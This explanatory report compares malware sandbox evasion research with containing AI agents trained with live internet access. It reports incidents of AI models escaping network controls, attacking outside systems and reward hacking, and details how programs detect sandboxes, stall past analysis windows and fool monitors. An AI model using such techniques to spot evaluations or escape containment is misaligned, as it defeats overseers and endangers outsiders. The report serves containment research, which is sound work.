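# What malware sandbox evasion research implies for containing AI agents trained with live network access

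## Malware sandboxes and the environments that train AI agents

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment for running untrusted code and observing what it does. Malware analysts have used sandboxes for about twenty years, and malware writers have spent that time trying to detect them, delay malicious activity until the analysis ends, or reach systems outside them. Developers of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and using software tools) now train and test their agents in similar environments, some of them connected to the internet. How much of what malware researchers learned about observing and containing hostile programs applies to an agent trained with live network access? The question became practical in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, several OpenAI models got around the controls meant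 to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October, after its Claude models had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites.

### One sample in a malware sandbox

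An analyst can study a suspicious program by reading its code, but malware authors scramble their code to slow this down. The alternative is dynamic analysis, which means running the program and recording its behaviour. A specialist can do this by hand, one program at a time. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018), a survey by Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues, attributes the move to automated sandboxes to the volume of new samples (programs submitted for analysis), which exceeded 600,000 a day at the security company McAfee in 2018.

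When a sample arrives, the system prepares a fresh virtual machine, which is a complete computer imitated in software, with its own operating system. One physical server can hold many of them. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) describes running each sample on a clone of a Windows 10 machine with two processors and 2 GB of memory. Each clone had its own isolated local network and full internet access over a dedicated line. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) describes a cluster of 150 virtual machines on a single server, which the researchers filled with documents and spreadsheets so that each would look like a computer in everyday use.

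*SoK*, Alrawi, Wong and colleagues' review of 84 papers on malware sandboxes, gives the usual order of events once the sample runs. The program copies itself somewhere less conspicuous, sets itself to start whenever the computer does, carries out its main task (stealing passwords, say, or installing other malware) and finally tries to contact its controller, the server its operators use to send orders and receive stolen data. Monitoring tools inside or outside the virtual machine record network traffic and changes to files, system settings and processes.

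The whole process takes minutes. *MLRan* (2025), which presents a dataset of ransomware behaviour, cites a 2021 measurement by Küchler and colleagues, who found that 98% of the code blocks that samples executed had run within the first two minutes. The figure counts only code that ran during observation, so a program that sleeps for a day would hardly show up in it. Even so, it has shaped practice, and Alrawi and colleagues advise starting with two minutes. The system uses the recording to produce a verdict of malicious or benign, or something more detailed, such as the malware family or a list of addresses to block. It discards the clone and starts the next sample from the same clean image.

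What a sandbox reveals about a program depends a good deal on how the sandbox is set up. Alrawi and colleagues ran 1,471 samples through two sandboxes. One was a commercial product to which they had added 18 applications, 280 fake documents and a script that moved the mouse and pressed keys. The other was a free product with its default settings. On average, the commercial sandbox exposed malicious network activity in 4.5 times as large a share of the samples as the free one did. For Agent Tesla, a widespread family of password stealers, the commercial sandbox exposed such activity in 47.5% of samples and the free one in none. Because the products themselves also differed, the comparison doesn't show how much the fake documents contributed. It does establish that seeing no malicious activity in a sandbox is poor evidence that a program is harmless.

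### One run in an RL environment

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and scoring the results. An agent makes its attempts in an RL environment, which consists of a task, the tools the agent may use, and a rule that converts the outcome into a numerical reward. One attempt at one task is called a run. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the sandbox platform at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, divides training into a loop of three stages. The model acts in the sandbox, the training software computes a reward from signals such as passed tests, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters.

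*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows a programming task through Amazon's version of this loop. The task includes a problem description, the code before it was fixed, and a set of tests. A worker process obtains a fresh sandbox with the necessary software. The model proposes a command, the sandbox executes it and returns the output to the model, and this repeats over many turns. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. The result becomes the reward, and the trainer releases both sandboxes. Grading in a separate sandbox keeps most of what the agent did to its own workspace from affecting the score. This matters because an earlier Amazon agent had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the score in a way the task's designers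 did not intend.

The update to the model compares several runs at the same task. Amazon uses group relative policy optimisation, which weights each run by its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If every run fails, the model learns nothing from the group, but a single success among eight runs shifts the model strongly towards whatever that run did. The experiments in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) also used eight runs for each of 16 tasks, so a single update needed 128 isolated environments in parallel.

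Many of these sandboxes are containers, which are lighter than virtual machines. A container has its own files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its neighbours on the same host. A virtual machine has its own kernel. DeepSeek runs most programming tasks in containers and offers small virtual machines for security work. Amazon's service executes model-written code in containers with administrator rights inside them, and Yan and colleagues state that they do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour. Malware researchers have been more conservative. All 38 studies of known malware in Alrawi's review used virtual or emulated machines.

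A malware sample runs entirely inside its sandbox, whereas most of an AI agent runs outside it. In Amazon's design, the model and the process that drives it stay outside, and only the agent's commands run inside. In the runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, a sandbox spent between 74% and 91% of its lifetime waiting for the model's next action. DeepSeek has recently moved the agent's supporting software into a sandbox, but the model still runs on separate machines. Wiping a sandbox therefore removes the files an agent left there but does not change the model, which carries whatever it learned from its last update into the next run.

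Huang and colleagues explain that an evaluation run goes through the same steps as a training run, except that the score is used to measure the model rather than change it. A weakness in those shared steps can therefore affect both.

### Why both need a network

Malware sandboxes allow network access so that a sample can call its controller. An analyst who wants a list of malicious addresses has to let the sample run far enough to try one, and some samples do little until they get a reply.

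Agents also need connections for more ordinary reasons, such as installing software packages. Before the July incident, OpenAI's research containers gave agents a command line, Python, a browser and the means to install packages, according to its technical report. The packages came through package mirrors, which are internal servers that supply copies of public software. Some workloads could also read web content through a centrally controlled cache. DeepSeek sets network permissions for each task, so a run may, for example, be able to reach only the public collection of Python packages.

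Blocking all network access can make an agent's score inaccurate. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference patches, which were already known to be correct, and 11 of them (about 2%) received a different verdict when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. That small share is a weak reason to open the network, and Amazon's current templates for programming tasks block all outgoing traffic anyway. But it means an agent can lose reward for a correct solution because of the sandbox's configuration.

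Live access, meaning a connection that carries an agent's requests to real internet servers, is easier to justify for training on search and websites. *DeepResearcher* (2025) describes training agents on real search engines and argues that a fixed collection of text lacks the disorder of the open web. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) supports this with a comparison of published research agents, in which those trained on static or simulated web data consistently did worse than those trained live. But the agents came from different teams and had different training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of live access.

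*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison of two models trained with identical settings, one on a local collection of wiki text and the other through a live search service. The live version was 1.88% more accurate on average over five benchmarks; the local one kept over 96% of that performance and trained 13 times faster. This was a single short comparison on one kind of agent, but it suggests that live access brings very little benefit when training agents to answer questions by search. Training agents to operate websites is harder to do without live access, since a substitute would have to reproduce how each site responds to clicks and forms, so *OpenWebRL* (2026), from the University of Illinois and Microsoft, trains its visual web agents on the real sites.

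### Three failures that "escape" runs together

People tend to say that a program "escaped" when any of three quite different things has happened.

A program that appears harmless in a sandbox may have recognised the sandbox and changed its behaviour. Malware researchers call this evasion, a term that Afianian and colleagues apply to techniques for staying hidden, avoiding detection or hindering analysis. Evasion makes the evidence unreliable without breaching the sandbox, because the analyst records an innocuous run and may pass a dangerous program as safe. The nearest equivalent for AI is evaluation awareness, a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

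Escape in the strict sense means getting past the sandbox boundary to systems that should be out of reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) uses "sandbox escape" only when a model does this by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox, and treats misconfigured sandboxes separately. OpenAI's July incident counts as an escape in this sense because its agents exploited flaws in a package service they had permission to use.

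The program can also do harm through a connection that was open from the start. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and it says that no model escaped. A connection can also be open by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which models were told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

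The three problems need different repairs. An analyst counters evasion by making the sandbox look more like an ordinary computer, while an operator counters escape by strengthening the isolation and patching the services that touch it. Neither repair addresses harm through an open connection, which depends on what traffic the operator allows and whether anyone is watching it. Making an exercise more lifelike may even increase that harm, because the agent has fewer clues that a company it has found is real. Anthropic concedes something similar, noting that such exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic-looking target does not show a model that it has left the simulation.

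### What each side wants from the box

Malware analysis and AI agent training are closer in scale than one might expect. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training jobs, and one unit of DeepSeek's platform handles about 3 million a day, with some 380,000 open at once. The largest malware study in Alrawi's review covered more than 31 million samples. The two fields differ more in repetition, adaptation and aim.

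| | Malware sandbox | RL environment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To detect a malicious program or learn what it does | To teach a model to complete tasks |
| What runs inside | The whole sample, finished before it arrives | Commands that the model writes as it goes; the model usually runs elsewhere |
| Who adapts | Malware authors, from one version to the next | The model, at each update |
| Number of runs | Often one per sample, sometimes a few | Several per task at each update, many thousands over a training job |
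| What counts as success | The malicious behaviour appears in the record and does no damage outside | The agent earns the reward by doing the task as intended and does no damage outside |

A malware analyst wants bad behaviour to appear. Fake documents and scripted mouse movements help to trigger it, and a sample that does nothing has usually wasted the analyst's time. Avoiding harm to outsiders is a secondary requirement, and researchers have not always written about it. Fewer than half of the detection papers in Alrawi's review discuss safety or ethics, as do about a third of the studies of known malware. Someone training an AI agent wants it to learn useful behaviour without harming anyone outside, and does not want it to attack a real server even if the attack would be instructive.

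Cybersecurity evaluations share features with both malware sandboxes and training environments. OpenAI and AISI had both switched off safeguards to see the most their models could do, which is similar to an analyst's reason for running malware. But they were running capable general agents that could change their approach from one step to the next, on infrastructure that resembles a trainer's. For this kind of test, the malware laboratory is the better model of how much containment to build.

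The difference in purpose changes the risk of an open network connection. An analyst opens one for a few minutes to see more of what a finished program does, whereas a trainer who opens one leaves it available over thousands of runs. If reaching an outside system happens to raise the reward, the next update makes the model more likely to try it again.

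## How malware recognises a sandbox and how analysts respond

An evasive malware sample checks its environment before doing anything harmful. If the environment resembles an analysis system, the sample exits, waits or does something harmless. It cannot directly detect an observer, so its author relies on artifacts, which are traces of the sandbox that a program running inside it could detect.

The survey *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* distinguishes tactics that depend on detecting the sandbox, such as checking a virtual device for its manufacturer's name, from tactics that don't, such as sleeping for an hour. The distinction affects which countermeasure analysts should choose, because disguising the sandbox doesn't stop a program that sleeps wherever it runs.

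### Traces of virtual machines and monitoring tools

A virtual machine needs imitation hardware, which makers of virtualisation software usually label. Network cards carry a manufacturer's prefix, disks and graphics cards have recognisable names, and helper programs appear in the list of running processes. Monitoring tools also leave traces. A debugger, which analysts use to pause a program and step through its instructions, alters the program's memory, and Windows records that a debugger is attached.

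*Towards an Understanding of Anti-virtualization and Anti-debugging Behavior in Modern Malware* (Chen, Andersen and colleagues, 2008) sorts such traces by the system layer where they appear and rates how hard each is to hide. Names are easy to hide, since the analyst can rename a process or intercept the malware's query and return a different answer. Flaws in how a virtual processor handles unusual instructions are harder to hide, partly because nobody has a complete list of the flaws.

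Timing is also difficult to disguise. Some instructions run more slowly in a virtual machine because the virtualisation layer has to intercept and imitate them, and a program can measure the delay by reading the clock before and after. Analysts can falsify the clock, but a sandbox that reported one constant false duration would still have failed the test used by the ransomware Locky, which repeatedly compared the durations of two operations with each other.

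Pepper, the tool behind the *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, counters this by varying how far it shrinks the measured times. It recognises 53 published evasion techniques and neutralises the 17 that could have exposed it. This monitoring slows the sample down. Programs took on average 115% longer to reach the same point under Pepper, so five minutes in the sandbox equalled about two minutes and twenty seconds of normal running.

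To test how much these traces matter in practice, Chen and colleagues ran 6,900 malware samples, collected between September 2006 and September 2007, on a physical Windows machine, in a virtual machine, and on a physical machine with a debugger attached. Each sample ran for two minutes, with no network traffic except domain name lookups. The researchers counted new processes and lasting changes to files and settings as malicious activity. They excluded samples with incomplete recordings and those that did nothing even on the plain machine, which left 6,222. About 4% of these did less in the virtual machine than on the plain machine, and about 40% did less under the debugger.

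Some of that gap may not be evasion. The 4% includes 75 samples that crashed in the virtual machine, and the paper gives no figure for how much two runs on the same machine differ. A debugger can also break a program by accident. But the debugger's effect was ten times that of the virtual machine, which suggests that malware authors of the time worried more about a specialist examining their code in a debugger than about automated sandboxes.

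Counting samples can also understate the problem, because a few widespread programs can account for most of the attacks victims face. Only 101 of the samples also appeared in a log of attacks on decoy computers. Of these, 69 did less under a debugger, and those 69 accounted for 93.9% of the recorded hits. With so few samples in common, that percentage could easily be a fluke.

### Waiting until the analysis ends

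A laboratory that receives hundreds of thousands of samples a day can't watch each one for long. In *Does Every Second Count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) measured how long real sandboxes run a sample by submitting a harmless probe that contacted the researchers' server every ten seconds. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it. Twenty-three ran it once, for between 30 seconds and four minutes. Another four shortened the probe's pauses, so all its messages arrived in a burst. The remaining five ran it several times over the month, but never for more than about three minutes.

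When malware delays its activity, analysts can skip the pauses or run the sample for longer. Skipping takes little computing time, but the sandbox must move its clock forward to match, or the program can detect that the pause was skipped. Longer runs reduce the number of samples a sandbox can process. In the experiment behind the two-minute rule, Küchler and colleagues tested what longer runs reveal by running 100,000 programs, 86,000 of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. Even samples that lasted the full 15 minutes executed over 90% of the code blocks they ran in total within the first minute, so the early burst of new code wasn't just a result of short-lived programs finishing early. After the first minute, the longer-running samples mostly repeated code they had already run, as a program does when it encrypts one file after another.

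Deliberate sleeping was less of a problem than its reputation suggests. About 14% of the malicious samples used an operating system call to pause, but three-quarters of those paused for less than a minute. Only 3.1% of all malicious samples slept for more than three minutes, and 2.3% for more than ten. Küchler and colleagues conclude that a sandbox that does not skip or shorten pauses will lose 2 to 3% of its samples this way.

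That estimate is probably too low. The researchers excluded the roughly one-tenth of samples that barely ran, and that group may include successful evaders, which would look just like broken programs. They also counted only explicit requests to sleep, but a program can waste time in other ways, such as waiting for an event that never comes. In the sandbox, the samples executed on average only 21.6% of the code blocks that the researchers could find in memory.

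Two minutes may also be too short for anyone interested in network behaviour. Küchler and colleagues cite 2011 work by Rossow and colleagues, who ran samples for up to an hour and saw only 23.6% of the contacted network addresses in the first five minutes. An analyst who wants to classify a program can stop early, while one who wants a list of servers to block has a reason to keep it running. But running each sample for an hour instead of two minutes cuts the number a machine can handle to one-thirtieth.

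### A computer that nobody uses

Even a sandbox that hides every trace of virtualisation can look odd because nobody is using it. The mouse pointer stays still, no documents have been opened recently, and few programs are running. Scripts like the one Alrawi and colleagues used can imitate a user fairly easily, but they only generate activity during the run and don't create a history of earlier use.

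*SandPrint* (Yokoyama, Ishii and colleagues, 2016) tested how recognisable sandboxes are as a group. Over two weeks in January 2016, the researchers sent 440 copies of a measuring program to 20 public analysis services. The program gathered up to 24 characteristics of the machine it ran on, such as memory size and installation date, and sent them back over the internet. The researchers received 2,666 reports and grouped them automatically by similarity into 76 sandboxes. A separate team sorted the reports by hand and disagreed in only one case.

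Only five of the 76 sandboxes were directly tied to the services that received the program. The others had obtained it because security companies share samples, so a few submissions gave the researchers a view of much of the industry. This was possible because the sandboxes ran whatever they received and let it use the network. Nine of the 20 services produced no reports, either because they blocked the connection or never ran the program.

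The team then trained a classifier to tell sandboxes from computers in everyday use, using reports from 50 users' machines and 152 from sandboxes. It made no errors in cross-validation, a procedure that repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest. Memory size alone gave 98.06% accuracy, because operators give each virtual machine little memory to fit more of them on a server. Up to three reports came from the same sandbox, so some sandboxes may have appeared in both the training and test data, which would inflate the measured accuracy.

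A second test avoids this objection. The researchers ran their program on three vendors' security appliances, which companies buy to screen incoming files. The classifier had not been trained on data from any of these appliances, but it correctly labelled all 40 reports as coming from machines without ordinary users. The appliances flagged some of the program's inquiries as suspicious, however, so malware that gathers too much information about a machine may draw attention to itself.

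Operators could remove many of these differences by giving each sandbox more memory and processors, but they would then run fewer sandboxes at once. They would also need to refresh the saved system image that every run starts from. Yokoyama and colleagues describe that work as laborious and error-prone, and operators have to repeat it for each operating system.

Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues (2017) argued in *Spotless Sandboxes* that even if operators hid all the technical traces, malware could look instead at wear and tear, the clutter that builds up on any computer through use. They counted this clutter on 270 users' computers in 35 countries, 98 sandbox instances and 22 fresh installations of Windows, and found that the averages differed widely.

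| Average per machine | Users' computers | Sandboxes | Fresh installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running processes | 94 | 35 | 41 |
| Files on the desktop | 34 | 6 | 3 |
| Different web addresses visited | 28,000 | 14 | 2 |
| Stored browser cookies | 3,000 | 135 | 2 |
| Days since the oldest system-log entry | 370 | 1,700 | 0 |

The last row shows the opposite pattern. The average sandbox had a system log going back more than four years and a browser that had visited 14 addresses. This is partly because a busy computer fills its log and overwrites the oldest entries, but many sandbox images really were old and unused.

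Miramirkhani and colleagues trained a decision tree on half the sandbox data and tested it on the other half. It separated sandboxes from users' computers with 92.86% accuracy. The tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that malware could easily carry. About half of the sandbox instances came from the crawlers of a single search engine, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. But the researchers collected only counts, to protect their volunteers' privacy. Malware could read the documents and messages themselves, so the distinction may be easier for it than it was in the study.

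The remedy is to make the system image look like a computer that has been in use for some time. The signs of use have to be consistent with each other as well as individually plausible, because they increase together as a computer gets older, and a program can check whether they agree. Miramirkhani and colleagues therefore built statistical models that estimate a machine's age from these signs, and an operator can use the models to create a consistent history. Someone still has to produce that history and keep it current.

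A sandbox's network connection can also expose it. In the SandPrint measurements, 29 of the 76 sandboxes always used the same internet address. The malware's controller can keep a list of such addresses and tell any sample calling from one to stop, even if nothing on the machine itself gives the sandbox away. Analysts can rotate addresses, and two of the sandboxes routed their traffic through Tor, a network that conceals where a connection starts. Other samples test whether the internet responds as it should, which can reveal a simulated service. A real connection passes these tests most reliably, but it puts outsiders at risk.

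### How common evasion is

Published estimates of how much malware tries to detect or evade analysis range from almost none to more than four-fifths of samples, and the *Longitudinal Study* collects several of them. In 2009 Bayer and colleagues found checks aimed specifically at Anubis, a public sandbox, in 0.03% of about 900,000 samples. In 2011 Lindorfer and colleagues reported that 25.56% of their samples tried to evade the same sandbox. In 2012 Branco and colleagues found techniques against virtual machines in 81.4% of 883 samples. Much of the disagreement comes from definitions, because counting the samples that contain a check gives a very different result from counting those that perform it during the run or those that change their behaviour because of the result.

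The *Longitudinal Study* counted the techniques that samples actually performed, across 183,340 programs. For 2016 to 2020, it used 20,000 malicious samples a year, with no malware family exceeding 5% of a year's total. Pepper gave each sample the answers it would have received on an ordinary computer, so that it wouldn't quit after its first check, before running the rest.

Many of the checks have innocent uses, which makes evasion harder to count. A program may read the mouse position to place a menu, or count the processors to divide up its work. To separate these uses from evasion, the researchers ran each of 10,000 samples twice, changing only the result of one check. For the four most common checks, the samples behaved the same way in both runs 92% of the time, so the researchers removed those checks from their statistics. For three debugger checks, the figure was only 4%. Removing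 the four checks avoids a large overcount but misses some real evasion, since one of them tests whether the machine is virtual.

By this measure, 32.0% of the 2016 samples that ran were evasive. The share fell to 29.8% in 2018 and rose to 40.4% in 2020. Among benign programs, it was 8.4%. Among malware from targeted campaigns, which well-resourced groups aim at chosen victims, it was 29.6%, so targeted malware was no more evasive than ordinary malware.

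In every group, the median evasive sample used one technique. About 68% of malware families had at least one evasive sample, but only 33 families used evasion in all their samples. An analyst who learns nothing from one sample may therefore do better to try another sample from the same family than to use a more elaborate sandbox.

Debugger checks grew more common over the five years, while checks for virtual machines declined. By the end, roughly 80% of evasive samples used a technique against debuggers, and 20% used one against virtual machines. The most common virtual machine check in 2016 and 2017, which looks for the manufacturer's prefix in the network card's MAC address, had dropped out of the top 20 by 2020. The researchers attribute the decline to companies now running many of their servers as virtual machines, which means malware that avoids them misses valuable targets.

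These figures stop in 2020 and cover only techniques that had already been published. Pepper can't count a check it wasn't built to detect, and a sample that used one successfully would have looked inactive. But more than 95% of the malicious samples that started showed substantial activity, which limits how many such cases there could have been.

### Whether a virtual machine can be undetectable

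Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues (2007) argued in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* that a virtual machine can't be made free of the traces that give a sandbox away. A virtual machine is compatible if ordinary software runs on it correctly, but it is transparent only if a program written to find differences from real hardware can't find any. After reviewing the known differences and possible countermeasures, they concluded that transparency is fundamentally infeasible, and impractical for performance and engineering reasons.

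Chen and colleagues give some of the reasons a virtual machine is hard to disguise as a physical one. Older processor designs include instructions that virtualisation software can't reproduce faithfully. Physical resources are even harder to reproduce, because the virtual machine shares them with the software that runs it, and that sharing has side effects. A program can also run a task whose speed depends on the exact behaviour of the hardware, and a virtual machine would need far more computing power than the machine it imitates to answer correctly and on time. The defender has to hide every difference, because an attacker can use any one of them to detect the virtual machine.

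Ether, a system from 2008, moved the monitoring out of the virtual machine and into the virtualisation layer beneath it. This removed many traces of the monitor but left those of virtualisation itself. Kirat and colleagues' later systems, BareBox (2011) and BareCloud (2014), ran samples on bare metal, meaning directly on physical computers. Their work supports Garfinkel's argument more than it refutes it, since the only way they found to remove the traces of virtualisation was to stop using it.

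Bare metal is expensive because a server that could hold 150 virtual machines runs only one sample at a time. The operator also has to restore it to a clean state without a saved virtual image. Monitoring is more complicated because there is no software layer underneath to watch from. Alrawi and colleagues associate speeding up the clock to defeat delays with emulated and virtual machines, so an analyst who moves to physical hardware may lose an easy way to deal with malware that sleeps.

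Malware can also detect a sandbox that runs on bare metal. A physical computer with a newly installed system has no browsing history, so the wear-and-tear test works on it just as well. Garfinkel and colleagues seem to have been right about virtual machines, and later work suggests that their conclusion also applies to any machine that an operator resets after every run.

The argument matters less in practice than it did in 2007. It concerns whether a program can tell virtual hardware from real hardware, but a malware author wants to tell an analyst from a victim. When most virtual machines belonged to researchers, detecting one was nearly enough to identify an analyst. Many potential victims now use virtual machines too, so a sandbox can be obviously virtual and still look like a machine worth infecting.

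### Finding evasion by comparing runs

Evasive malware behaves differently in different environments, so analysts can detect it by running the same sample in several environments and comparing its behaviour. The *Longitudinal Study* credits Balzarotti and colleagues (2010) with the idea of a "split personality" in malware. They and later researchers, including Lindorfer and colleagues and the BareCloud team, used this approach. Analysts don't need to know which artifact the sample noticed.

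To automate this, the analyst turns each recording into a set of actions, such as "write this file" or "change that setting", and measures how much two sets differ. A common measure is the Jaccard distance, 1 − |A∩B|/|A∪B|. The fraction is the number of actions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The distance ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common.

Chen and colleagues, for example, examined a variant of the Storm Worm. On the physical machine it took four actions, writing two files, running one of them, and changing a setting to disable the firewall. In the virtual machine it only changed the firewall setting. The two sets share one action out of four, so the distance between them is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Under the debugger the program quit without changing anything, which gives a distance of 1.

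Now suppose the program gives the file it later runs a new random name each time, as malware often does. Two runs on the same physical machine then share only two actions, writing the other file and changing the firewall setting. The other two actions in each run count as different because the file name differs. Together the runs contain six distinct actions, so the distance is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. An analyst who treated any distance above 0.6 as evasion would catch the real case at 0.75 but would also wrongly flag these two runs, which differ only in a file name.

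Replacing random names with a placeholder solves the problem in this example. The distance between the two physical runs falls to 0, while the distance to the virtual machine stays at 0.75. If the placeholders are too broad, they merge actions that are different and hide some evasion along with the noise. Runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to names, such as a controller that answers in one run but not the next, or a downloaded file that changes in between.

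As a precaution, analysts usually run the sample more than once in each environment and check whether its behaviour varies more between environments than between runs in the same environment. With three runs in each of three environments, every sample needs nine runs.

False alarms matter more when evasion is rare. Among 1,000 samples, 40 would be evasive at the 4% rate that Chen and colleagues found for virtual machines. If ordinary randomness pushes 5% of the other 960 over the threshold, the analyst gets 48 false alarms and at most 40 true ones. This would be harder with an AI agent, because its attempts at a task vary far more than repeated runs of a finished program. Analysts would need many more runs to establish what is normal.

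Comparison also misses evasion when every environment looks artificial, because the sample stays quiet in all of them and the distance between the records is 0. Adding a physical computer helps against a program that checks for virtual machines, but not against one that checks for browsing history when all the systems are fresh. A program that sleeps through every run also produces matching records. At least one environment has to be convincing enough, and run for long enough, to bring out the hidden behaviour.

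*Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* recommends a different approach, path exploration, in which the analyst forces the program down branches it would not take by itself. In principle, this could expose hidden behaviour whatever condition the malware's author chose, including a delay. Küchler and colleagues object that the overhead is too high for services that process samples in bulk. Path exploration therefore suits a small number of samples that analysts already have reason to suspect, and comparison can help identify them.

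### Making real machines look like sandboxes

Since evasive malware hides its malicious behaviour when it detects analysis, a defender could try to make ordinary computers look like analysis systems. Chen and colleagues built simple tools that gave a physical Windows machine a few signs of a virtual machine and of several debuggers, mostly by changing recorded names and returning false answers to common queries. They wanted to show that the idea works and did not try to cover every known check.

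The researchers ran their samples with and without the disguise and compared 6,205 of them. With the disguise, 610 samples did less harm, 27 deleted themselves and 19 crashed. These 656 samples are about a quarter of the 2,625 that had held back in a real virtual machine or under a real debugger, which is a good result for such a superficial imitation. But they are only about 11% of all the samples tested, and the rest went ahead despite the disguise.

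In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran those 656 samples again and recorded their network activity. The disguise prevented 70.5% of the connection attempts that the samples made on a plain machine, compared with 99.2% for a real debugger. The samples were therefore less active on the network as well as on the machine, but the researchers had picked them for responding to the disguise, so the figure doesn't apply to malware in general.

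Attackers could respond by testing more carefully. The imitation changed the result of one standard check for debuggers but not the underlying record, so a program that read both would find a contradiction. Chen and colleagues reply that the contradiction is also a sign of a guarded machine. They also argue that an attacker loses little by mistakenly sparing one victim, but running in front of an analyst can expose the whole operation. A cautious malware author should therefore make the program quit at any single warning sign.

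That reasoning depends on analysis systems being rare among the computers that malware reaches. As real victims moved to virtual machines, making a computer look virtual stopped deterring much malware, and it would deter even less if many defenders did it. Pretending to have a debugger attached has probably remained more effective, since debugger checks had become common by 2020.

The disguise might also interfere with legitimate software. Some commercial software, especially video games, uses the same techniques to prevent copying and tampering, and some of it may not run on a computer made to look as if a debugger is attached. Chen and colleagues expected little trouble because ordinary programs seldom check for signs of analysis, but the *Longitudinal Study* found at least one evasive technique in 8.4% of benign programs, in a collection that included few commercial games.

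## Imitation internet services

Many laboratories use imitation services, which are local programs that answer a malware sample's network requests in place of the real servers. These give the sample the replies it needs without putting outsiders at risk.

### One request through an imitation network

Netresec's 2019 tutorial *Installing a Fake Internet with INetSim and PolarProxy* describes a typical arrangement. The malware sample runs on a Windows machine whose only network connection is to a second machine. The second machine runs INetSim, a free collection of imitation internet services for Linux, and forwards no traffic to the outside.

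To download a file from its controller, a sample first queries a name server to turn the controller's name into a numerical address. INetSim's name server answers every query with its own address, so the sample sends its request there, and INetSim's web server returns a stock page. Some samples skip this lookup and use a numerical address written into their code, but a firewall rule redirects their traffic to the same machine whatever its destination. Outgoing mail goes to a local mail server, and a recorder keeps a copy of everything.

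The analyst now has the controller's name, the exact wording of the request and any data the sample sent with it, which may be enough for a blocklist. But the imitation service returned a few lines of placeholder text instead of the program or list of commands the sample was written to receive, so the sample's next steps may reveal little about what it would do on a victim's computer.

INetSim can also imitate file transfer, chat and time servers. Help Net Security's *Analyze the network behavior of unknown malware samples* describes a mode in which every service that reports the time gives the same false time. The analyst can also make the error grow or shrink during the run. This helps with malware that gets the date from the network and waits for a particular day.

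### Encryption and unfamiliar protocols

Encrypted web traffic is harder to imitate because a website has to prove its identity with a certificate that carries its name. INetSim loads one certificate when it starts and presents it for every site, so the name is nearly always wrong. Netresec warns that some malware will quit when it notices the mismatch. Encryption also hides the content of the traffic from the recorder.

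Netresec's remedy is its own product, PolarProxy, which sits in front of INetSim. It creates a certificate for whatever name the sample requested, decrypts the traffic and saves a readable copy. This works because the analyst has configured the Windows machine to trust certificates that PolarProxy issues. Malware that ignores the machine's settings and accepts only its own controller's certificate would still reject the connection.

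An imitation network also has to identify which service a sample is trying to reach. By convention, each service has its own port, a number the receiving computer uses to choose which program handles the traffic. Ordinary web traffic uses port 80, for example. Malware often breaks this convention, and an imitation network that relies on port numbers will then respond as the wrong service.

FakeNet ran on Windows and was meant to be easy to set up, whereas INetSim came with "some assembly required" (Sikorski, 2014, *Counterfeiting The Pipes With FakeNet 2.0*). FLARE, a research team at the security company FireEye, introduced FakeNet's successor, FakeNet-NG, in 2016 and brought it to Linux the following year.

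*New FakeNet-NG Feature* (Haigh, 2017) describes a feature that lets FakeNet-NG recognise services by content. A proxy accepts the connection and examines the first data the sample sends, decrypting it if necessary. Each imitation service then scores how well the data fits its protocol. The web service, for example, checks for the opening word of a web request and adds a point if the port is commonly used for web traffic. The proxy passes the connection to the service with the highest score. In Haigh's example, malware sent an ordinary web request to port 81, and FakeNet-NG answered it correctly.

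One service sends back whatever it receives. Its score is always one, so it handles any traffic that no other service recognises. Echoing keeps the connection open and may prompt another message, but a malware sample that uses a private protocol will rarely accept a copy of its own message as a valid reply.

Gorecki, Freiling and colleagues (2011), in *TrumanBox*, observed that malware often stays inactive when one particular server is missing, and built a system to imitate the relevant parts of the internet. They report that it prevents many of the threats of running malware with an internet connection and lets analysts study a wider range of malware. But someone has to decide in advance which parts are relevant and how they should behave. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti (2012), in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems*, make this their main objection to generic services,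 because malware often uses modified standard protocols or custom ones.

### Replaying recorded conversations

Graziano and colleagues instead learned the replies from recordings. Their system, Mozzie, collects the traffic from several runs of a sample that had internet access. For each server the sample contacted, it builds a finite state machine, a map of the possible conversations. Each point on the map holds a reply from the server, and each path from that point describes a request the sample might send next. When the sample runs again, Mozzie follows the map and gives the recorded replies, without being programmed with the protocol's rules.

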